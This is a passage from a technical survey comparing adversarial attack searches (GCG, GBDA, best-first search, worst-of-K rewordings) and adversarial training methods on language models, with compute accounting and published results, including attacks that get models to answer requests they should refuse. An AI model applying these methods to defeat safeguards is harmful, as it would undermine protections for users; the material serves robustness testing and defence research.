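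$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+G_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+G_{iv})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to one token, so the model's input is close to a real sample. For example, if $\Theta$ is 0 for "cafe" and $\ln 2$ for "bistro", their probabilities are one third and two thirds. If the noise is 0.5 for "cafe" and 0.1 for "bistro", the weights are 43% and 57% at $\tau = 1$, and 5% and 95% at $\tau = 0.1$.

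The attacker then adjusts $\Theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)$$

The first term, $\ell$, falls to zero once the model scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the third penalises text that is less similar to the original $x$. Neither penalty is a hard limit, so the attack can change the meaning somewhat to cause an error.

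After the search, the attacker samples ordinary texts from the learned probabilities until one causes an error or the sample limit is reached, which Guo and colleagues set at 100 per text. This stage is again a random search, but with a generator that the gradient has adapted to one text. The attack reduced accuracy on IMDB reviews from 93.0% to 3.0% for BERT and from 93.8% to 7.6% for GPT-2.

Some of these errors may not be real mistakes. In a test of whether two sentences contradict each other, one published example changes "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", which probably changes the right answer. Automatic similarity scores were mostly above 0.8, but such scores are poor at detecting reversals of meaning.

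GBDA needs the attacked model's weights and a language model that judges fluency and uses the same tokens. For BERT, the researchers had to train this language model themselves. The search used 100 steps with ten noisy samples each, which takes about as much computation as 3,000 forward passes, counting only the attacked model. It can replace tokens but not insert or delete them. About 2% of tokens changed when the researchers converted the result to text and tokenized it again. For example, the attack could produce "juicy" as "jui" and "cy", but tokenizing the word again could give "juic" and "y". The researchers measured accuracy after this conversion and found that the changes made little difference.

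Gradients from one model can also improve a random search against another model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Guo and colleagues learned the sampling probabilities on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 samples against BERT, using only its predicted labels. BERT's accuracy on news articles fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, after an average of 107 samples.

Neither discrete swaps nor continuous relaxation is always better. Skapars and colleagues recovered 79.5% of the hidden inputs with their own relaxation, far more than with GCG, but they also cite a competition on finding planted triggers in which GCG did better than GBDA.

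### Perturbations that never become words

An attack used in training may not need to be readable. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) designed *FreeLB* to improve accuracy on ordinary text and did not try to produce real adversarial examples. Their method adds a shift $\delta$ to the input embeddings. The shift starts at a small random value, and projected gradient descent then changes it in steps of length $\alpha$ to increase the model's loss, keeping the length of $\delta$ within a fixed limit.

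Ordinary adversarial training uses the gradient for the weights only at the end of the gradient ascent. FreeLB collects it at every step, because the same backward pass produces the gradients for both the perturbation and the weights with almost no extra computation. After K steps, FreeLB updates the weights once with the average of the collected gradients.

Training on the average of K random copies cancels the slope, as the MaxUp section explained, but FreeLB's points lie progressively further uphill. If the loss is a straight line and the shift stays within its limit, they lie 0, $\alpha$, $2\alpha$ and so on up to $(K-1)\alpha$ along the gradient from the random start. The average loss over many random starts is then

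$$L + \frac{K-1}{2}\,\alpha\,\|g\|$$

FreeLB therefore penalises a steep loss, much as worst-of-K does with Gaussian noise. With K = 1 the penalty disappears, and FreeLB is the same as adding random noise. Each FreeLB training step takes the equivalent of 3K forward passes, compared with K + 2 for worst-of-K, so at K = 3 they take 9 and 5. FreeLB needs no generator, filter or synonym table.

The method raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind. These scores measure performance on ordinary text, not robustness to rewording.

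An embedding attack can miss word changes that an attack on text would find. In the toy example, a shift of length 0.5 along the gradient raises the loss by 0.21, but the nearest word is a full unit away, so the shift lands between words and never reaches "cafeteria" or "diner". A model can therefore learn to resist every shift of that length and still fail on a synonym. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attack as strictly stronger than an attack on text because it can make changes that no text can, but it would be strictly stronger only if it could also make every change that text can.

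Ebrahimi and colleagues found some evidence of this gap. Their HotFlip attack fooled an ordinary character-level classifier on 98.2% of texts. Training with shifted embeddings lowered that rate to 87.4%, and training on real character changes chosen by the gradient lowered it to 69.3%. The comparison is biased towards the real changes, because they came from a faster version of the attack used in the test.

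### Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing

A developer can also try to make the shift behave like a paraphrase. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez started with the 100 requests in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues. For each request, they measured how far the worst paraphrase lay from the original in one of Llama-2-13B-chat's middle layers. These paraphrases tended to be further away than usual, and the distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the drop in answer quality.

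Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, adds a learned shift $\delta$ to that kind of internal representation. It looks for the longest shift that barely changes the loss:

$$\max_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |L_\delta - L_0| \le \epsilon$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss on the reference answer and $L_\delta$ is the loss with the shift applied. The limit is enforced by a penalty whose weight grows when the loss changes too much and shrinks otherwise. After several steps, the developer holds the shift fixed and trains the model to give the reference answer despite it. The procedure mixes these updates with ordinary fine-tuning.

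The inner search departs from the min-max objective because it looks for the longest shift, not the most damaging one. Fu and Barez keep the loss nearly constant because they expect that a paraphrase with the same meaning won't raise it much. But a damaging paraphrase does raise the loss, so the limit seems to exclude the cases that the training is for. A stable loss also doesn't show that the meaning is unchanged, and no step checks whether the shift matches any sentence.

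The paper reports gains of 0.5 to 4 percentage points in worst-case win rate over ordinary fine-tuning on the same benchmark:

| Model | Requests | Ordinary fine-tuning | Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | Best of the other methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 1.44 | 1.99 | 3.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 1.85 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 0.04 | 4.01 | 2.50 |

On Llama-3-8B, training the model to give consistent outputs across real paraphrases worked best. On Mistral-7B, adding one paraphrase for each of 10,000 training requests reached 1.64, slightly above the latent method. The learned shift came first only on Llama-2-13B.

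All of these win rates are very low, and a few requests can account for the differences. One certain win adds 1 point on 100 requests and 2.5 points on 40. The paper also removed parts of its method and compared the resulting versions with the full method on Llama-3-8B. In that test, the full method scored 4.98 instead of 1.99. The gap between these two results for the same method is more than five times the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the limit on the loss lowered the score to 1.56 in the same test, so the limit may help in practice even though the reasoning behind it is doubtful.

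## Attack strength for the same amount of computation

GCG takes many small steps and worst-of-K tries many independent candidates, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount of computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) uses a common rule for counting arithmetic operations. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and a backward pass takes about $4N$. (In this section, $N$ is the number of parameters, not tries.) For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 200 tokens, a forward pass takes about 3.2 × 10¹² operations.

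### The price of a GCG step and of a random rewording

A GCG step with 128 candidates uses 128 forward passes to score them and the equivalent of three more to compute the gradient, for a total of 131. Running 128 steps therefore takes the equivalent of 16,768 forward passes, with which worst-of-K could score 16,768 random rewordings.

Some attackers also have the model write an answer at each step and have a judge grade it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) gives the total cost of such a step as

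$$(128+3)\cdot 2NL \;+\; 2NL_{\text{gen}} \;+\; 2N_J L_J$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens the model processes for each candidate, $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the answer, and $N_J$ and $L_J$ are the judge's parameters and the tokens it processes. The paper reaches the 3 by another route, allowing 2 for the backward pass and half as much again for handling gradient entries for the whole vocabulary. The difference hardly matters, because replacing the 3 with a 2 or a 4 changes the total by about 1% for large models.

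The gradient takes up a somewhat larger share of the running time than of the operations. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) timed an ordinary GCG attack on Llama 3 and found that each step took about 0.1 seconds to compute the gradient and 1.2 seconds to choose the best candidate. The gradient therefore took roughly 8% of the time, compared with 2% of the operations in the example above.

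The computation needed for random rewordings depends on the generator. A synonym table adds almost none, but a paraphrasing model has to write every candidate, and writing a token takes about as many operations as reading one. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, counted 3.8 × 10¹² operations for a 256-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, close to what the rule predicts. The table below shows how many rewordings a tester can try with the computation of 128 GCG steps, if each paraphrase is as long as the original and the generator reads the original once for all K. The last column applies the quantile formula.

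| Generator | Forward passes per candidate | Affordable K | Share of worst rewordings hit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym table | 1 | 16,768 | worst 0.018% |
| Paraphrasing model a tenth the size of the tested model | 1.1 | 15,244 | worst 0.020% |
| Paraphrasing model of the same size | 2 | 8,384 | worst 0.036% |
| Paraphrasing model ten times the size | 11 | 1,524 | worst 0.20% |

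The shares are of different generators' outputs, so a smaller share isn't necessarily better. The worst 0.2% of a strong model's paraphrases may do more damage than the worst 0.018% of a synonym table's output. The large generator is at a further disadvantage in running time because it writes one token at a time. Beyer and colleagues note that using fewer operations saves time only if the tester generates many texts in parallel.

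Using a judge to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning adds computation, because the judge has to read both texts. If the judge is the same size as the tested model, this takes about two more forward passes per candidate. The tester can avoid most of these passes by first computing the tested model's loss on every candidate, then judging candidates from the highest loss down and stopping at the first one that passes.

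Counting forward passes also overstates the computation used by attacks that change only the end of a text, because the model can store its work on the unchanged part and process only what follows. If an attacker varies the last 10 tokens of a 210-token text, each new candidate takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full forward pass. A rewording usually changes words throughout the text, so the model can reuse little of its stored work. When Howe and colleagues moved their attack from the end of the text to the beginning, it needed so much more computation that they ran it only once instead of repeating it with different random seeds.

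### Word swaps under a fixed budget

Ivgi and Berant measured how the share of broken texts grows with the number of forward passes, giving every search the same permitted word swaps. Random sampling started well because a random version can change many words at once, then fell behind because it doesn't use earlier scores. TextFooler's share also rose quickly and then levelled off. After a few hundred forward passes, their own guided search was ahead.

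That method, best-first search, saves forward passes at each step by hiding one word at a time to find the position that most affects the model's output, then trying synonyms only there. For an average IMDB review, this takes about 97 + 4 = 101 forward passes, while trying every single swap takes about 350. A greedy search that tries every swap did poorly. It can make only five changes with 2,000 forward passes, although the rules allow about 25. Best-first search also keeps its earlier texts, so it can return to the second-best one if the best doesn't lead to a successful attack. Without this backtracking, it broke fewer texts, especially on BoolQ.

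The following shares of originally correct texts, calculated from Ivgi and Berant's accuracy figures, are for ordinary models and up to 2,000 forward passes per text:

| Search | IMDB texts broken | BoolQ texts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22% | 27% |
| TextFooler | 25% | 20% |
| Genetic attack | 42% | 38% |
| Best-first search | 47% | 41% |

At this budget, best-first search broke about twice as many texts as random sampling on IMDB and about 1.5 times as many on BoolQ. But random sampling beat TextFooler on BoolQ, so using the model's scores does not guarantee an advantage.

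None of these searches uses a gradient. A gradient could replace the 97 forward passes that find the important position with the equivalent of three. If the attacker then checked the ten most promising swaps, each step would take 13 forward passes instead of 101, allowing nearly eight times as many steps for the same computation. The actual saving depends on how often the ten include a harmful swap, and on how many synonyms have a different number of tokens from the word they replace.

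### Budgets of 50 to 1,000 queries

Random search does best when queries are scarce. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, studied attackers who see only the predicted label. All the label-only methods they compared begin in the same way, by swapping random words for random synonyms until the label changes. The methods differ only in how they then remove unnecessary changes, so they share one success rate, which is that of the random start. For BERT, the paper compares it with two older attacks that also see the model's probabilities:

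| Dataset | Queries allowed | Random start | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 50 | 91% | 14% | 33% |
| MR | 150 | 95% | 73% | 63% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87% | 40% | 45% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93% | 75% | 76% |

TextFooler and TextBugger use many of their first queries to rank the words by importance. With a small budget, they often run out of queries before making enough swaps to change the label.

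However, the random start does better partly because it has fewer restrictions: it checks each synonym's part of speech but can change any number of words. Under Ivgi and Berant's stricter rules, random sampling succeeded on only 22% of IMDB reviews with 2,000 forward passes, compared with 87% for the random start with at most 400. Both attacked versions of BERT, so most of this difference probably comes from which rewordings were allowed. The difference is also much larger than the one between random and best-first search under Ivgi and Berant's rules.

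Many of the extra successes are probably invalid. Ten volunteers labelled altered texts from five of the label-only methods, after each method had undone as many of its changes as it could. On MR, between 63% and 70% of their labels matched the original label. On IMDB, 91% matched for LBA, the paper's own method, and between 64% and 89% for the others.

LBA's stage for removing changes tests guided sampling on a small budget. It repeatedly proposes one random swap and decides at random whether to try it, with higher odds for swaps that keep the text fluent and close to the original, and for positions where changes have already led to errors. Two rival methods, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, instead estimate a gradient from the labels. On IMDB with 400 queries, LBA's final texts differed from the originals in 4.2% of their words, compared with 14.1% for TextHoaxer and 19.9% for LeapAttack. With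 1,000 queries the figures were 3.7%, 8.8% and 9.3%, so the gap narrowed.

This is evidence against estimating gradients from labels, which takes many queries, but not against computing them with a backward pass. LBA also differs from worst-of-K because it learns from earlier answers. The comparison counts only queries to the attacked model, but LBA also runs GPT-2 and a sentence-embedding model to assess its proposals, including some that it never sends to the attacked model. This could easily take more computation than the queries when the attacked model is BERT, which is about as large as the smallest GPT-2, but it would be negligible for a large commercial model.

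### Random tokens against tokens chosen by gradient

Howe and colleagues compared GCG with a random attack on classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, built from the open Pythia models. The random attack adds ten tokens, each drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, to the end of the text and runs the model, repeating with ten new tokens until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. This is worst-of-K with the zero-one loss and early stopping. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible endings.

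GCG searched the same endings with 128 candidates per step. On three tasks (detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews and comparing two passwords), it took ten steps, the equivalent of 1,310 forward passes. The random attack made up to 1,280 tries, so the two had almost the same budget. On the other three tasks, GCG took two steps, or 262 forward passes, so the random attack's budget was nearly five times as large. Howe and colleagues describe GCG as the stronger attack.

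For each attack, more computation raised the success rate smoothly. They describe the trend with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of texts on which the attack succeeds and $\kappa$ is the computation spent on each text. The odds of success therefore grow in proportion to $\kappa^a$. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and an attack succeeds on 10% of texts, so the odds are 1 to 9. With 100 times the computation the odds become 10 to 9, or 53%, and with 10,000 times they become 100 to 9, or 92%. When $\rho$ is close to one, the share of texts on which the attack fails falls in proportion to $\kappa^{-a}$, the same power law that the Beta model gives for random tries.

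The slope $a$ depended on the model and task. For the random attack on Pythia, extra computation generally helped less against larger models on five of the six tasks. The exception was deciding which of two words is longer, where it helped more.

Larger models were not always more robust. Ten GCG steps fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every IMDB review and the largest on fewer than 20% of them. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

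Howe and colleagues also measured how much more computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of texts as the developer uses more for adversarial training. They used GCG for both the attack and the training. On logarithmic scales, the slope of attack computation against training computation was below one for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer who quadrupled the training computation would force the attacker only to double the attack computation. Larger models gave the defender a better starting position, though, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more computation than defending it. The attacker needs computation for each text, while the developer trains once, so the slope compares how fast the two amounts grow and not their absolute size.

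### Forcing random strings with 10¹⁷ operations

A benchmark in *Claudini* (2026) gives the largest measured gap between random and gradient-guided search. The task is to find 15 tokens that make a model output a given string of ten random tokens. Every method gets 10¹⁷ operations per string, which is at most about 290,000 forward passes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The score is the loss on the target string, so lower is better for the attacker:

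| Model | GCG | GCG with tuned settings | Random search | Hill-climbing by random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 12.03 | 15.39 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 9.82 | 13.59 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 17.45 | 20.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 12.74 | 16.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 9.62 | 12.42 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 12.33 | 15.73 |

Judging by their size, these numbers seem to be averages per target token. A model that gave equal probability to each of 150,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 150{,}000$, or 11.9. If so, random search ended with a loss close to that of blind guessing, and hill-climbing ended with a higher one. GCG made real progress but was still far from forcing the model to produce the target string, since a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% per token.

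The benchmark's hill-climbing method adapts one that draws independent random edits and keeps the best. The adapted version edits the best text found so far and keeps only improvements. The benchmark therefore has no result for pure worst-of-K, in which each draw is independent of the others.

Attacks that used gradients did not always do well. GBDA, which searches over word probabilities, had an average loss of 11.01, slightly worse than the 10.51 of LLS, a gradient-free method. Some other gradient-guided methods scored worse than random search, although the researchers had removed parts of several attacks that were designed for other tasks. Tuning GCG's settings lowered its average loss by 1.17, so a comparison between two attacks can also depend on how carefully each was tuned.

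### These tests allow text that no rewording would contain

Howe and colleagues let the attacker use any tokens, as does *Claudini*. Worst-of-K rewordings must keep the meaning and usually must be readable. One of Howe and colleagues' altered examples ends with "obliv& pitchersC ( effects@&@ Ade". The correct label stays the same, so the model's error is real, but no synonym table or paraphrasing model would write this.

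The restriction also reduces how much computation a gradient can save. A 20-token passage has about a million possible single swaps, and a GCG step takes about 7,700 times fewer forward passes than trying them all. An average IMDB review has about 350 permitted swaps, and the 13-pass step described above takes only 27 times fewer passes than trying them all. Both figures are upper limits on the advantage, because a step that tries only a short list of swaps can miss the best one.

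The results with arbitrary tokens are therefore weak evidence of how much better a gradient-guided attack would be at finding damaging rewordings. Measuring that would require running a gradient-guided search and worst-of-K on the same synonym table with the same number of operations, which none of these papers did.

### Predicted gradients and repeated answers

Replacing the exact gradient with a predicted one makes GCG faster without making it weaker. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tested both versions on requests that a model should refuse. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded on 49% of requests with exact gradients and 51% with predicted ones. Against Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17% and 19%. Predicted gradients produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second. Since the backward pass is a tiny part of the operations in a large batch, a speed-up this large suggests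 that the batches were smaller or that computing the gradient took far more time than its operation count implies.

The attacker first has to fit the predictor to the particular model and type of prompt, which takes time. In a related attack on embeddings, the time saved made up for this after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked prompts, so an attacker testing a few hundred texts would lose time.

Predicted gradients widen GCG's lead over random search, but another result from the same experiment makes that lead look smaller. Against Llama-2-7B, a single random ending with no search succeeded on 8% of the requests, while GCG succeeded on 17% after scoring many candidates over many steps. Against Qwen2.5-3B, the single random ending succeeded on 6% and GCG on 49%. The paper did not test the best of many random endings, which would have used as much computation as GCG and succeeded more often than a single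 ending.

Beyer and colleagues found that attackers usually spend too much on improving the prompt and too little on sampling answers to it. One GCG step costs about as much as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens, yet a standard GCG attack samples a single answer at the end. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much this wastes:

| GCG steps | Answers sampled | Approximate cost, in sampled answers | Success rate |
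|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 461 | 22% |
| 5 | 50 | 510 | 46% |
| 250 | 1 | 23,001 | 37% |
| 250 | 50 | 23,050 | 79% |

An attack run for five steps with fifty sampled answers succeeded more often than one run for 250 steps with one answer, and it used about a forty-fifth of the computation. Across all the attacks and models tested, sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal computation. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, one of the other four attacks consistently found better prompts as they ran. Some of the success that earlier work attributed to clever search may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

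These extra samples are repeated answers to one prompt. For the same number of answers, new wordings are on average at least as likely to reveal a failure, but they take more computation because the model has to read each one. Beyer and colleagues count 3.2 × 10¹² operations for reading a prompt and 3.8 × 10¹² for writing an answer. Fifty answers to fifty wordings thus take about 1.8 times as much computation as fifty answers to one wording, not counting the computation needed to write the wordings. Repeating one wording is more efficient if failures depend mainly on luck, but new wordings are worth the extra computation if failures depend mainly on the wording, as they do for the most reliable current models.

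### Which search to buy

The best choice depends on what the tester can see, which changes count as valid and how much computation is available:

| Access | Permitted changes | Budget per text | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or answers only | Word swaps | Up to a few hundred queries | Random swaps |
| Probabilities | Word swaps | Up to about 100 forward passes | Worst-of-K |
| Probabilities | Word swaps | Several hundred forward passes or more | Best-first search |
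| Weights | Any tokens | Enough for ten or more GCG steps | GCG |
| Any | Free paraphrases | Any | Worst-of-K, with the best affordable generator |

The limit of about 100 forward passes comes from long texts like IMDB reviews, where best-first search needs that many for its first step. The search needs far fewer for a short sentence, which may have so few versions that the tester can score them all. Between 100 and a few hundred passes, the two methods are close enough in strength that the simpler one is a reasonable choice.

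A tester with access to the weights and a list of permitted swaps has no direct evidence for choosing a search method. Best-first search is the safer choice because experiments on word swaps have measured its advantage over random sampling. Adding a gradient is worth trying on long texts with many synonyms, where finding the important positions takes most of the forward passes.

GCG isn't an alternative for free paraphrases, because it replaces tokens one at a time and a paraphrase can change the whole sentence. The tester mainly has to decide how to divide the available computation between a better generator and a larger K. With a generator ten times the size of the tested model, each candidate takes 5.5 times as much computation as with one of the same size. *Hallucination-R1*'s results suggest that a larger generator can be worth the extra computation when K is small, since DeepSeek-V3's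 lead over Qwen2.5-7B as a generator shrank from 12 percentage points with one paraphrase to 3 with five.

Worst-of-K is also useful alongside a stronger search, because a guided search that finds nothing gives no quantile guarantee. With 2,000 forward passes per text, a tester can use the first 200 on independent random rewordings and the rest on best-first search. If the model gets all 200 right, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1.5% of what the generator produces for that text. The guided search still has 1,800 passes, and the tester can skip it for texts where a random rewording has already made the model fail.

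## Training on random rewordings compared with training on attacks

Because a developer has to repeat the search throughout training, the cost of a single update decides which searches are affordable.

### Cost per update

An ordinary update takes the equivalent of three forward passes and a worst-of-K update takes K + 2, so worst-of-K costs as much as

$$\frac{K+2}{3}$$

ordinary updates. This assumes that the program keeps the winner's forward pass, which means holding the intermediate results of all K copies in memory until scoring ends. A program that is short of memory can discard them and run the winner again, which raises the cost to $(K+3)/3$.

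Gradient ascent on the embeddings needs a forward and a backward pass for each of its $T$ steps, followed by a normal update on the shifted text. It costs $T+1$ ordinary updates. The two methods cost the same when $K = 3T+1$, so ten random rewordings cost as much as three gradient steps. (A careful program can skip the gradients for the weights during the ascent. This saves about a third of each step, and three steps then cost as much as K = 7.)

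| Method | Forward passes per text | Ordinary updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, or one random copy | 3 | 1 |
| Worst of 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst of 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Three steps of gradient ascent | 12 | 4 |
| FreeLB with four steps | 12 | 4 |
| Worst of 1,000 | 1,002 | 334 |
| Ten GCG steps with 128 candidates | 1,313 | 438 |

The argument for training on the worst of K random rewordings is that they are real texts. If both methods only shifted embeddings, the gradient attack would be much more effective for the same compute. In 768 dimensions, the worst of ten noisy copies achieves 5.6% of the largest loss increase possible under a linear approximation, while a single gradient step achieves all of it.

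Another advantage of paraphrases is that a developer can write them once and store them, as Kamalloo and colleagues did. A gradient perturbation is out of date after the next model update, so the developer has to recompute it each time.

Storing the paraphrases saves the most computation when the generator is large. Suppose a paraphrasing model ten times the size of the trained model writes ten paraphrases of each text, which takes about as much computation as 110 forward passes of the trained model. If training goes through the data three times and the generator writes new paraphrases each time, a worst-of-10 update takes 41 times the computation of an ordinary one. Storing the paraphrases reduces this to about 16 times. But the model then sees the same ten wordings on every pass and may memorise them.

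### Eleven ways of training on word swaps

Ivgi and Berant compared random copies, gradient training and search-based attacks, using the same set of permitted word swaps for each. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and SST-2, and RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, for three epochs. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the ranking of the methods is more useful now than the exact scores.

In the table below, robust accuracy is the share of texts on which neither best-first search nor TextFooler found an error with 2,000 forward passes each. The number in brackets is training time as a multiple of ordinary training time. "Offline" methods attack a finished model once, and "online" methods attack the current model at every step.

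| Training | IMDB | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2 (1×) | 50.0 (1×) | 80.5 (1×) |
| FreeLB | 62.5 (1.8×) | 55.8 (3.9×) | 82.1 (1.8×) |
| 1 random copy, unselected | 50.3 (1.5×) | 52.2 (2.1×) | 83.5 (1.9×) |
| 4 random copies, unselected | 57.0 (4.5×) | 58.4 (5.1×) | 83.6 (3.8×) |
| 8 random copies, unselected | 60.9 (8.0×) | 61.3 (9.3×) | 83.3 (5.4×) |
| 12 random copies, unselected | 60.1 (11.5×) | 63.0 (13.2×) | 84.2 (6.3×) |
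| TextFooler, offline | 49.0 (56.1×) | 61.5 (8.6×) | 83.5 (3.0×) |
| Best-first search, offline | 54.3 (60.0×) | 62.3 (63.2×) | 84.6 (5.4×) |
| Worst of 1,000, online | 68.5 (249.3×) | 66.0 (280.4×) | 84.9 (14.8×) |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4 (58.0×) | 65.3 (28.1×) | 84.0 (3.9×) |
| Best-first search, online | 78.9 (270.7×) | 68.7 (215.9×) | 85.3 (21.1×) |

Online best-first search gave the most robust model on all three datasets. On IMDB it nearly doubled robust accuracy, but training took 271 times as long. The largest loss of accuracy on unaltered text was 0.8 points, on SST-2, and no method lowered accuracy on IMDB or BoolQ.

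The choice of method makes little difference on SST-2. The average sentence has only a few permitted versions, so one random copy covers much of the set. Training on one random copy gained 3.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the best method.

FreeLB's results are mixed. It took four gradient steps on both IMDB and BoolQ, so training should have taken about four times as long on each. The 3.9 for BoolQ fits, as does the 1.8 for SST-2, where FreeLB took two steps, but the 1.8 for IMDB looks too low. If the true figure is nearer 4, FreeLB took about as long as four random copies on IMDB and was still 5.5 points more robust. On BoolQ, four random copies beat it by 2.6 points but took somewhat longer, and on SST-2 a single random copy beat it in the same time. The random copies had an advantage in this test because they came from the same swap list as the attacks, and FreeLB didn't use that list.

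Ivgi and Berant conclude that random copies are better than offline augmentation, which was then common practice. This is clearly right on IMDB, where four random copies gave a more robust model than offline best-first search in less than a tenth of the time. On BoolQ it depends on the attack, since offline TextFooler matched eight random copies in slightly less time.

### The missing small K

According to the paper's abstract, random sampling gives impressive gains in robustness and makes training about ten times faster than offline augmentation. This doesn't support worst-of-K with a small K, because the table has no results for a small K with selection. The variants that need little compute select nothing, so they are random augmentation. The online variant that does select used K = 1,000, and it was among the slowest methods in the table on the two datasets with long texts.

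Adding such a row would have been feasible. Half of each batch in the online runs consists of originals, so worst-of-10 would take about five times as long as ordinary training, the same as training on each original plus four unselected copies. In the Gaussian theory, the expected maximum of ten draws is nearly half that of a thousand (1.54 against 3.24) and takes about a sixty-seventh of the computation. This experiment doesn't show whether robustness would increase with the number of draws in the same way.

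Training with K = 1,000 was an inefficient use of time. On IMDB it beat twelve unselected copies by 8.4 points but took 22 times as long. Online TextFooler came within 1.1 points of K = 1,000 in less than a quarter of the time, and online best-first search beat it by 10.4 points with 9% more time. All the online results on IMDB and BoolQ are single runs. Repeated runs with random copies on IMDB had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 points, so the 1.1-point gap could be chance, but the 10.4-point gap probably isn't.

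A second set of tests attacked the models with each search separately. On IMDB, accuracy in percent was:

| Training | Random search | TextFooler | Genetic attack | Best-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.1 | 70.2 | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| Worst of 1,000, offline | 74.8 | 74.7 | 59.1 | 52.9 |
| Worst of 1,000, online | 87.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1 | 84.2 | 73.7 | 69.7 |
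| Best-first search, online | 87.0 | 84.9 | 81.9 | 79.0 |

The model trained on the worst of 1,000 random rewordings and the model trained with best-first search both scored 87.0% against random search, so a tester using only random rewordings would call them equally robust. Against best-first search, the first model scored 68.5%, and the two models' scores differed by 10.5 points. A developer who trains with worst-of-K should therefore test with a different method.

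The two rows for the worst of 1,000, which use the same generator and the same K, show how much it matters to attack the current model. Under best-first search, selecting once against a finished model (offline) added 3.0 points, and selecting against the current model at every step (online) added 18.6. Part of the difference may come from variety, since the online version also draws new copies each time. On BoolQ, the online version scored only 0.7 points higher than the offline one under the same attack.

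The model trained online on the worst of 1,000 rewordings scored 60.1% on BoolQ against best-first search alone, but the main table gives 66.0% against best-first search and TextFooler together. Adding an attack can't raise robust accuracy, so the two numbers can't describe the same model on the same texts. If 60.1% is right, training on twelve unselected copies did better on BoolQ in about a twentieth of the time.

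### The worst of eight random edits to source code

Some work on computer programs does use a small K with selection. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) trained models to predict a function's name from its body. Many edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a statement that never runs, leave a program's behaviour unchanged but can still cause a model to predict the wrong name. In one example, a model correctly named a function "indexOfTarget", but adding two lines that print a message changed the prediction to "search".

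The researchers used eight kinds of edit. Most of them leave a blank to fill, such as the new variable name. They compared four ways of training:

- ordinary training
- random augmentation, with one random edit added for each program
- worst-of-8, which applies each kind of edit once, fills the blanks at random and trains on the version with the highest loss
- gradient training, which is the same except that the gradient fills the blanks

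They then attacked every model with one gradient-filled edit per program. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a predicted name for containing the right words and no others. Averaged over the four datasets, they were:

| Training | Recurrent model, unaltered | Recurrent model, attacked | code2seq, unaltered | code2seq, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 39.4 | 22.2 |
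| Random augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 39.6 | 22.1 |
| Worst of 8 | 39.1 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Gradient | 39.1 | 33.5 | 40.4 | 28.1 |

The recurrent model reads the program as a sequence of words, and code2seq reads paths through the program's grammatical structure. Under attack, worst-of-8 achieved about two-thirds of the gradient method's advantage over random augmentation on the recurrent model and half of it on code2seq.

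Only part of the gain from worst-of-8 training is robustness. On the recurrent model, it scored 6.7 points higher than random augmentation under attack, but most of that lead comes from a 5.4-point higher score on unaltered programs. The attack lowered the score by 8.9 points after worst-of-8 training, compared with 10.2 after random augmentation and 5.6 after gradient training.

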